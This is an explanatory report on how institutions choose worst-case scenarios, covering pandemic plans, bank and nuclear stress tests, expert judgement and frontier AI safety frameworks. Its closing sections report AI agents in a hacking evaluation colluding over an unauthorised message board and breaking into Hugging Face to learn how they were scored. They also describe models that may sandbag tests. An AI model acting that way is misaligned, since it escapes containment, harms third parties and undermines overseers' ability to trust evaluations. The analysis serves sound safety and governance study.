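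The review also shows that when the pandemic began, local services in most areas of England and Wales were not prepared for the published worst case of 750,000 deaths. Not many more areas were confident that they could handle the medium assumption of 210,000 to 315,000. Hine thought it would be wrong to imply that they could cope with the higher number. The official figure was more than 1,600 times the 457 deaths that occurred, but that ratio does not measure how far Britain over-prepared, because most areas had not prepared for that many deaths.

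### American banks in 2020

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published the scenarios for its annual stress test. In the harshest one, American unemployment peaked at 10% in the third quarter of 2021. Actual unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, two months after the scenarios were published.

On that measure the scenario was much too mild, yet the large banks survived comfortably and ended the year with higher capital ratios than they started with. One reason is that unemployment fell almost as quickly as it had risen, to below 7% by December. Many people can keep paying a mortgage through two months without work, but far fewer can through a year. House prices also rose, although they fell by more than a quarter in the scenario.

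The other reason is public support. In March, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion that included payments to households, loans to businesses and extra unemployment benefits. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages could postpone their payments. The Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of bonds and limited what banks could pay their shareholders. Nobody knows how the banks would have fared without this help, so the episode doesn't show that they were strong enough to withstand 14.7% unemployment. It shows only that an institution can survive even when the most prominent number in its scenario was too mild.

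### The argument from cost

As Frame and colleagues argued about OFHEO's test, a scenario that later proves too mild may still have been the right choice, because one harsh enough to rule out failure might cost more than it saves. The planner who bore the whole loss in the earlier calculation chose ten units of protection, which left a 10% chance of disaster and a total expected cost of £20 million. To reduce the chance to 1%, she would need 100 units, which would cost £100 million and cut her expected loss from £10 million to £1 million, for a total of £101 million. If she stops at ten units and the disaster happens, an inquiry will find her protection inadequate, although her decision was correct.

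Hallett takes the opposite view of pandemics, arguing that the cost of Covid-19 proves that money spent on preparation "will be vastly outweighed by the cost of not doing so". She compares the cost of preparing with the damage from a disaster that has already happened, and leaves out how unlikely it was beforehand. But her conclusion may well be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic on that scale costs Britain £300 billion and has a 1% chance of starting in any year. Preparation that reduced the damage by a tenth would be worth up to £300 million a year.

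The cost argument also depends on an accurate estimate of what protection costs. It can justify limiting the height of a sea wall, but it is a poor excuse for leaving every backup generator dependent on the same exposed pumps, or for OFHEO's failure to re-estimate its model with existing data, because those errors would have been cheap to correct.

### The American rule on worst-case analysis

The United States once made worst-case analysis a legal duty. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a regulation requiring agencies to include a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing and was either too expensive to obtain or beyond current science. For a proposed oil port, an agency might have to describe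 what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo.

The rule was popular at first, but agencies came to resent the time and expense. An opponent of a project could always imagine something worse than the worst case in the study and ask a court to send the study back. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) abolished the rule. Agencies still had to consider unlikely but catastrophic effects, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture".

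The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still required worst-case analysis in a dispute over a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington state. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. According to the court's transcript, Charles Fried argued for the government that the law required a hard look at the effects and that more information was sometimes less. On 1 May 1989 the justices agreed that an environmental study need not contain a worst-case analysis. In 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 wording, and left agencies to rely on the statute and their own procedures.

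The 1986 wording was a reasonable compromise. It limited how far agencies had to take their analysis, without requiring anyone to calculate a probability first. Under such a rule, SARS and MERS would have been reason enough for British officials to assess a coronavirus pandemic. The rule's weakness is that a danger may lack evidence simply because nobody has studied it.

### Why the rarest limits are the hardest to check

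Counting how often events exceed a limit works best when they exceed it fairly often, but institutions care most about limits that are rarely exceeded. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) measured this difficulty in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*. They simulated 10,000 histories of shaking in an invented region where the hazard map was correct by construction, and compared each history with a 500-year map.

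Shaking should exceed the mapped level at 10% of sites within 50 years. In simulated histories of a region with earthquakes as infrequent as in north-western Europe, the average share was 10%, but the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to about 90%. A real country has only one history, so its share may be far from the average. Vanneste and colleagues calculated that 50 years of observation in such a region could fail to reveal that a map understated the hazard by as much as 93%. In a region as active as California, errors of about 20% to 30% could go unnoticed.

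The Italian results at the 2,475-year level have the same weakness. The stations should have recorded about two exceedances in total, and the building-code map would have passed with up to five. If the true rate were twice what the map implied and the stations were independent, the map would still have passed about 70% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the rarest levels are right, although the much larger counts at the 50-year level are good evidence that the more common levels are not too mild.

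Counting failures also gives a flood one centimetre above a wall the same weight as one three metres above it. Where losses have a fat tail, a standard can therefore fail exactly as often as promised and still expose people to far greater losses than they expected.

This method can hardly be used on pandemic plans. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, which is too few to test a scenario even if every government had attached a probability to its own. To judge whether a plan's scenario is too mild, an outsider has to examine how officials chose it, including which diseases they considered and what they assumed about the response.

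## Methods for finding worse scenarios

Planners usually start with an event, such as a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and work out the damage. In a *reverse stress test*, they start with the institution's failure and search for the least extreme events that would cause it. They therefore don't have to decide first how bad a shock can plausibly be, a decision that made many scenarios before 2008 too mild.

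### Searching backwards

Suppose a bank has capital of £10 billion. It loses £0.5 billion for every percentage point that house prices fall and £1 billion for every point that unemployment rises. If *h* is the fall in house prices and *u* the rise in unemployment, the bank runs out of capital when

0.5*h* + *u* = 10.

The two shocks probably also make each other worse. A borrower who loses her job can normally sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is now worth less than she owes. An analyst can allow for this with an *interaction term*, here an extra loss of 0.05*hu*. The table shows how far unemployment must rise for the bank to fail.

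| Fall in house prices | Breaking point, no interaction | Breaking point, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 4 points | 8 points | 6.7 points |
| 8 points | 6 points | 4.3 points |
| 12 points | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| 16 points | 2 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 points | 0 points | 0 points |

An analyst who tests two shocks one at a time will miss their interaction, because the interaction term is zero whenever either shock is zero.

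To find the least extreme of these combinations, the analyst needs a common scale. Suppose the two shocks are independent, with standard deviations of 8 points for house prices and 3 for unemployment. House prices alone would have to fall by 2.5 standard deviations to break the bank, and unemployment alone would have to rise by 3.3. The distance of a combined shock from normal conditions is

√((*h*/8)² + (*u*/3)²).

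Without the interaction, the nearest breaking point is 2 standard deviations away, where house prices fall 12.8 points and unemployment rises 3.6 points. With the interaction, it is about 1.7 standard deviations away, where house prices fall 10.2 points and unemployment rises 3.3 points. If both shocks follow normal distributions, the interaction raises the chance of failure from 2.3% to about 4%.

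### Thousands of simulated futures

Real scenarios involve dozens of variables over several years, and nobody can solve them with one equation. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) instead simulated a huge number of possible futures and picked out the bad ones. They used a European Central Bank (ECB) model of 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks. In each run they drew economic shocks at random from past ones and varied the model's parameters, since those are only estimates. The model includes some second-round effects. Banks short of capital lend less, which weakens the economy, and they pay more to borrow.

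The simulations began at the end of 2022, when the banks' combined capital ratio was 15.2%. The table shows the ratio in the middle and at the edge of the worst 1% of simulated futures, along with the chance that it would be below 10%.

| Years ahead | Median | Edge of the worst 1% | Chance of falling below 10% | What the worst futures had in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 11.8% | 0.2% | Inflation, rising interest rates, falling asset prices |
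| 3 | 14.2% | 7.2% | 2.8% | A recession with falling asset prices |
| 5 | 13.8% | −3.2% | 9% | A recession lasting the whole five years |

A negative ratio means losses have used up all the capital. The five-year figure is partly due to the model's harsh assumptions that banks cannot issue new shares and that no government rescues them.

The one-year result is interesting because the usual recession scenarios had left out the kind of rise in interest rates that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. But the simulations began when inflation was already high, so they do not show that the method would have found this danger in 2020.

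Aikman and colleagues also found that a moderate slowdown barely affected the banks' capital, but beyond a certain point, a slightly worse economy caused much larger losses. Some supervisors make a scenario harsher by multiplying every shock by the same number. If they stop just short of that point, they will conclude that the banks have plenty of spare capital.

A search that draws randomly from past shocks can combine them in new ways, but it can't produce a single shock larger than the largest in the data. When Aikman and colleagues drew from curves fitted to the data instead, the worst scenarios became more extreme. They also warn that an outcome with a probability of 0.2% is too rare for the estimates to mean much.

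The scenarios analysts find also depend on how they define failure. Aikman and colleagues' *Enhancing Financial Stability* (2024), a shorter account of the work, compares a search for low capital with one that gives equal weight to low capital and weak lending. Falling asset prices were a major cause of low capital but mattered less for lending, which depended more on inflation-adjusted interest rates. A supervisor who defines failure only as lost capital may overlook a future in which banks survive by refusing to lend.

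The simulation results also give some support to ordinary stress tests. The European test of 2023 used a single adverse scenario, which for most large banks was about as severe as the worst tenth of simulated futures. The results for smaller banks were mixed, and some had faced only a mild test.

### What happened when 110 banks tried it

In 2026 the ECB made the large banks it supervises run their own reverse stress tests. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the results. Each of the 110 banks had to invent a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its capital ratio by at least three percentage points, without assuming any new government support. The banks came up with many different crises, including a wider war in Ukraine, conflict over Taiwan and cyberattacks. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East.

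A reverse stress test partly answers one of the main objections to stress tests, that a supervisor can keep making the shock worse while still using a model that understates losses. When the loss is fixed in advance, such a model produces an absurdly severe scenario, which invites questions, whereas in an ordinary test it produces a small loss, which everyone welcomes. But the reverse test doesn't correct the model. If the bank in the first example would really lose £1 billion for each point off house prices, a 10-point fall would ruin it, but its analysts would report that it could survive any fall of up to 20 points.

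Some banks needed larger shocks than others to lose the three points. ECB Banking Supervision pointed out that a bank that needed an implausibly severe scenario might really be safe, or its model might respond too little to shocks. A few models produced smaller loan losses as the economy got worse.

To investigate further, supervisors could use the method Aikman recommends in his article for the Systemic Risk Centre and ask every bank how much capital it would lose from the same simple shocks, such as a given fall in commercial property prices. If two banks with similar loans report very different losses, at least one of their models probably needs correcting. This method would miss errors that all the banks share. To find those, supervisors would have to compare old forecasts with later losses.

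The ECB's test was also mild for a reverse test. The ECB chose a target of three points because national banking sectors that lost capital over the past 15 to 20 years typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. A loss slightly worse than that of a typical bad year is far from failure, and a single bank can do much worse than its country's average. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target, but the ECB did not require any bank to identify what would make it fail.

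Many banks also assumed that they could lose this much capital without much trouble finding cash. Supervisors require a bank's cash and easily sold assets to equal at least 100% of the money likely to leave in a month of stress. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186% to 163%. The ECB found that many banks had not properly modelled how lost capital can frighten away lenders and depositors.

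### Several scenarios instead of one

A committee that has to agree on one scenario tends to soften it. Aikman and colleagues report that European officials often make the scenario milder when refining it, to make it more comparable across countries. With several scenarios, a country facing an unusual danger can keep its own severe case without imposing it on everyone.

The Royal Academy of Engineering gave the British government similar advice in 2021, and Hallett later made it a formal recommendation. The main drawback is the staff time required. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks, each scored on seven kinds of harm, which makes 910 scores. Three scenarios for each risk would need 2,730 scores, plus the evidence and expert review behind them. Varying every assumption would be impossible, since five assumptions with three possible values each produce 243 versions of a single risk.

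Officials can limit the number of scenarios by asking whether a second one would require anything that the first does not. A pandemic that kills 900,000 people instead of 820,000 requires only more of the same preparations. A separate scenario is warranted if people spread the virus before they feel ill, because that would require mass testing even if fewer people died.

Banks can generate scenarios more easily because they have so much data. *MuSE* (Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues) describes a program that simulates many adverse scenarios from the past behaviour of daily financial indicators. No such record exists for new diseases or terrorist attacks, so people still have to invent those scenarios.

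More scenarios can also give decision-makers an excuse to prepare for less. If officials present a mild, a moderate and a severe case, a minister with a tight budget may choose the moderate one and treat it as the forecast. Officials can make this less likely by giving each scenario a purpose, such as setting the size of a stockpile or checking whether a plan still works when a key assumption fails.

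### Raising the water until something breaks

After Fukushima, European regulators applied a similar method to nuclear plants. In 2011 and 2012 they ran stress tests in 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine, to find cliff edges, the points at which slightly worse conditions would lead to a much worse outcome. Operators first checked whether each plant met its design basis. Then they assumed steadily worse earthquakes and floods and noted which equipment would fail, and when. They also had to assume the loss of outside power, backup generators and cooling water in turn, however unlikely each seemed.

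Suppose a plant has a design flood of 5 metres. At 5.3 metres, the water covers the access road, which is inconvenient. At 5.6 metres, it enters the room that contains both backup generators, leaving the plant on batteries that last six hours. The plant has a margin of 60 centimetres before a cliff edge. The engineers can raise the room's doorstep or move one generator upstairs without first agreeing on how often a 5.6-metre flood occurs. TEPCO spent the last years before the Fukushima accident on that kind of disagreement.

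A cliff edge can also be a time limit. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that at four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. It found that nearly every plant needed improvements and estimated that these would cost €10 billion to €25 billion across the European Union.

France required an extra, specially protected diesel generator for each reactor that would stay in service. Its operator, EDF, also set up a rapid response force to bring pumps, generators and trained crews to a damaged plant within 24 hours. American plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry stored more at two new national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Keeping equipment far from the plant reduces the risk that one flood will disable all of it. Fukushima Daiichi had many generators, but they were vulnerable to the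 same flood.

No European or American plant has since had an accident like Fukushima's, so the evidence that these measures would work comes from drills and engineering calculations. Portable pumps help only if crews can reach the site and connect them in time. The reviewers found that countries measured their margins differently, especially for floods and extreme weather, and asked for common guidance. The method still requires estimates of the hazard, because a margin of 60 centimetres is reassuring only if the water is unlikely to rise that far. It also did not cover sabotage, which governments examined separately.

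### Exercises with many firms

A plan that looks sensible for one institution can fail when others try to do the same thing. Suppose ten investment funds each expect to borrow £1 billion from the same bank in a crisis, and the bank will lend £3 billion in total. Each fund survives its own stress test, but together they are £7 billion short.

In its reverse stress test, the ECB found that 40% of the banks planned to recover by selling loans or other assets and 22% by raising new capital. One bank could probably do either, but if dozens tried at once, buyers would be scarce and prices low.

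A *system-wide exercise* is designed to find such conflicts. The Bank of England (2024) ran the first to include both banks and other financial firms across a whole system. The Bank gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes and funds a hypothetical two-week crisis in which markets fell sharply and a hedge fund defaulted. The firms reported what they would sell, whom they would ask for money and whom they would refuse. The exercise ran over several rounds so the Bank could examine how one firm's actions affected the others.

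Many funds expected to borrow more through *repo*, short-term loans secured on bonds. The banks had the cash but mostly would not lend more, and some might not even renew existing loans. Firms also tried to sell company bonds faster than anyone would buy them. Some sellers were pension schemes that needed cash for funds they had invested in, much as in the British bond crisis of 2022. The government bond market coped, but the Bank of England warned that a little more selling would have exhausted the banks' willingness to buy. It also noted that some firms had larger reserves than the rules required and could reduce them later.

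A bank's own model could hardly have revealed these conflicts, because they came from what other firms intended to do. The Bank of England responded partly by creating a facility to lend directly to insurers, pension schemes and similar funds in a severe crisis. But the firms gave their answers with no money at stake, and frightened traders may behave differently. The exercise also took 17 months from its launch in June 2023 to the publication of its results.

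A second exercise, begun in December 2025, covers private markets, where companies borrow and raise investment outside public exchanges. The Bank of England's governor wrote in a letter that these markets have grown greatly over two decades and have never faced a recession at their present size. In June 2026 the Bank sent participants a scenario with a five-year global recession, described in its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). The Bank expects to publish its final report in early 2027, so the 2024 findings are the latest complete results.

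Conditions can change a lot in that time. By November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was warning that the complicated financing of AI investment was linking more parts of the financial system. A two-day war game would be less thorough, but an institution could repeat it whenever the danger changed.

### Who should write the scenario

An outsider has less reason to choose a comfortable scenario, as the International Monetary Fund's bleak results for large banks in 2020 loosely suggest. But outsiders also know less about the institution. A consultant writing a flood scenario for a hospital may not know that the only spare key to the generator room is kept in the basement. In the Bank of England's exercise, only the banks could say whom they would refuse to lend to.

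One method is for the supervisor to choose the size of the loss and the banks to work out how it could happen, as in the ECB's reverse stress test. This prevented banks from making the test easier by choosing a mild recession, but still let them use what they knew about their own weaknesses. The ECB then compared 110 answers, which no single bank could have done.

Either the bank or the supervisor can still weaken this arrangement. A bank may describe an exotic war to avoid discussing its property loans, and the ECB found that some scenarios had no clear connection to the bank's most exposed business. The supervisor may also set too small a loss, because bad results are awkward for supervisors. An outside body could set the loss instead, and the supervisor could check the banks' reasoning.

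### Premortems and structured expert judgement

Organisations without much data can still make better use of people's opinions. In a *premortem*, a leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why, then everybody reads out their reasons and the team revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. A premortem makes criticism part of the task, so a junior employee can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal.

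In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told that it had definitely happened. These experiments are the source of a claim advocates often make, that premortems improve people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But the researchers only counted and classified the reasons, and did not test whether those reasons predicted real failures.

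Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, as they usually are, but it does not show that the revised plans would have worked better. A premortem takes less than an hour, so even a small benefit probably justifies it.

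A premortem lists dangers but gives no probabilities. *Structured expert judgement* is a way of estimating those probabilities. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organiser scores them on how often the truth falls where they said it would and on how narrow their ranges are. The organiser then weights their answers to the real questions in proportion to their scores, and excludes experts who score too low.

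Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten test questions, and only five of the ranges contain the true answer. If her ranges were as reliable as she claimed, she would do this badly or worse about once in 600 tests. She is almost certainly overconfident, even if she has had a distinguished career.

Such overconfidence is common. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies with 320 experts and found that about seven in ten experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy. On test questions they had held back, weighting the experts by performance beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies.

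Weighting experts by their past accuracy is better supported by evidence than premortems are, but that evidence comes from questions with known answers. Nobody can check an expert's record on pandemics that kill a million people, and someone who is good at estimating next year's flu cases may be no better than others at judging such pandemics. The method also fails if every expert shares the same mistake. Before Covid-19, for example, weighting experts' answers to a question about influenza would not have produced a coronavirus scenario. A premortem held first, with people from outside the field, might have suggested one.

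### Deciding which scenarios deserve money

All of these methods produce too many frightening scenarios for anyone to prepare for them all. Critics can fairly object that someone must still choose among them, and that choosing requires the guesses about probability that a reverse test seemed to avoid.

Deciding whether to buy a protective measure is often easier than estimating the probability that it will be needed. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent damage of *D*, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it is greater than *C*/*D*. For example, a £2 million watertight door that would prevent £1 billion of flood damage is worth buying if the chance of such a flood during the door's life is above 0.2%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 5% can still agree to buy the door. A £300 million sea wall that prevented the same damage would be worth buying only if the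 chance were above 30%, and it would prevent much less damage once the door was in place.

One measure may also help in several scenarios. A watertight door works whether the water comes from the river, the sea or a burst main, so planners should add the chances of all three. The method is less useful when the damage is uncertain, or when the threshold falls in the middle of the range of experts' estimates. Then somebody has to make a judgement that others may reasonably dispute. An institution can still record which scenarios it found but decided not to pay to protect against, who accepted the risk and what new evidence would reopen the decision. TEPCO's managers had an estimate of a 15.7-metre wave for almost three years, with no deadline for deciding what to do about it.

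## How frontier AI assessments set their worst case

TEPCO had no rule requiring its managers to act when a new estimate exceeded the old one. Frontier AI developers have written such rules for themselves. In a *safety framework*, a developer lists dangerous things a future model might be able to do and the safeguards required once a model can do them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI.

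AI developers set their limits on what a model can do, much as a swimming pool might require a lifeguard wherever the water is more than 1.5 metres deep. The pool's manager can measure the depth but can't know in advance how many people will get into trouble. When developers also name an amount of damage, it is a minimum. OpenAI, for example, calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, so a harm that killed a billion would also count. Unlike flood planners who prepare for a river to rise four metres, AI developers therefore don't cap the size of the disaster. They can still make mistakes in the other steps of making a scenario.

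### The current rules

The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

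OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two risk levels for each. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

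Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a lighter assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

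Public rules now overlap with the companies' own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by a model acting on its own, or loss of control.

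| Rules | Harms covered | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost |
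| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | Severe harm |
| EU code, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale |
| SB 53, 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by an unsupervised model, loss of control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion lost, in one incident |

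None of these rules has a simple pass mark. OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds the opinions of experts who have tried to misuse the model. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader analysis and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. California's law and the EU code let companies define their own capability thresholds, though the code requires them to estimate the risk and allow a safety margin.

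### What falls off the list

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

The requirement that a danger be measurable is the condition most likely to hide a serious one. OpenAI cannot track a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for, just as British officials left out a larger SARS-like outbreak that had no estimated probability. But OpenAI lists such dangers separately as "research categories". In 2025 these included nuclear weapons and models that act for long periods without direction, deliberately do badly on tests, copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards. Outsiders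 can therefore see which dangers OpenAI has postponed, whereas nobody could have learned from the British register that officials had left out a coronavirus pandemic.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. European rules have since brought the subject back, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the EU code and SB 53, has a category for harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no levels for it, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence campaign depends on its audience and on how many accounts spread it, and neither exists in a laboratory. With no levels set, though, nobody has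 decided in advance how persuasive a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is for cyberattacks. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and wants to cover other obligations in separate documents. It must still explain in each regular risk report how it chose which dangers to assess.

California lawmakers left another kind of gap by limiting the definition to a single incident. If criminals used one model for 500 unrelated thefts of $4 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. The Cabinet Office warned in 2019 that relying on one representative scenario could similarly hide cumulative risk.

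### Fifty deaths or thousands

The figure of 50 people in SB 53 did not come from any calculation of what society can tolerate. An early analysis for the California Assembly describes a version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis describes one with a threshold of 50. The $1 billion threshold was already in the earlier version.

In its document for regulators, OpenAI counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while in its own framework the financial threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI says the higher threshold gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Anthropic uses no figure in its policy and handles the legal definition separately.

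A lower threshold brings more events into the assessment but has little effect on how strong the safeguards are. The developers mostly decide that by *uplift*, how much a model helps an attacker beyond what he could do without it. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 30% more likely to succeed than the model before it, and the company would act if the chance doubled. No model would reach that limit if it were compared only with its immediate predecessor, but after five models the attacker's chance would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7 times what it was at the start.

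OpenAI avoids this error by comparing attackers who have a model with attackers who have only the tools of 2021. Anthropic similarly sets its threshold for new weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is one of the better features of these frameworks. A similar one would have helped the Army Corps of Engineers when the land under New Orleans was sinking.

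But Anthropic can also justify a decision by *marginal risk*, the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If five companies sell similar models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, although the five together may be very dangerous. Anthropic has recognised part of this problem and promises to report when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

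Security standards also set an upper limit on the strength of the attacker they must withstand. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers its current standard covers. It reasoned that weapons-makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one, and that few employees were capable of theft. This limit works like a design basis, because theft by an exceptionally capable insider is a known danger that the safeguards are not required to stop.

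### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The result is a lower bound on the model's abilities, because a model may fail at a task it could do with the right instructions, tools or number of attempts.

Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is about 18%, so testers who try 10 times will probably see no successes and may conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98%. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one, and may have months to try.

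Such errors have occurred. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. The company considered the risk of a large underestimate low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to draw out a model's full abilities as a standard part of such policies, but testers can have that intention without knowing how much they have missed.

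A test can also be too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability. A perfect score shows only that the test had no questions too hard for the model. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed security flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported.

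Engineers usually deal with such uncertainty by adding a margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests to leave a sixfold buffer in computing power between a model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number, and it now relies on arguments that a model is far enough from the danger level. That was honest about the state of the science, but even an arbitrary margin protects people when the estimate is wrong, while an argument may contain the same error as the test.

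In its governance framework, OpenAI now explicitly treats a single round of testing "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, as it did with Astra on 7 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Further tests confirmed the assumption, and on 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

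More capable models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI intends to work around the deception or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, which could make much of the evidence suspect. This would be a common-cause failure, because one untrustworthy model could weaken both the safeguards and the tests of them.

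### The trial with 153 novices

A student may get excellent instructions from a model and still ruin the experiment, so a lower bound on what the model can do is not a lower bound on the harm people will do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They were asked to complete a core set of biology tasks, with some randomly assigned to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet.

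Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If developers had judged the danger only from models' written answers to biology questions, they might well have overestimated it.

With only nine successes in total, though, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7, a modest hindrance, to 2.6, a substantial benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about people who already have a technical degree, the group Anthropic's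 threshold describes.

### Accidents inside the tests

In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents (models that use tools and act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

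OpenAI had described much of this danger fifteen months earlier. In the cyberattack section of its framework, it warned that models able to bypass monitoring or *sandboxing* (the isolation of a program from other systems) could undermine its ability to control every other risk. It added that a model would need to act for long periods without direction to do this. OpenAI still classed that ability only as a research category, and had not defined a level of autonomy at which it would tighten its tests.

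OpenAI had also misjudged where the danger would arise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered riskiest. The monitoring did not cover every other run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work, which must have seemed like a lot for monitoring tests before July.

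Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This may be true, but in a capability evaluation, testers who want to know the most a model can do have to remove such safeguards. The harder they try to avoid underestimating the model, the more the safety of the test depends on how well the test environment contains it.

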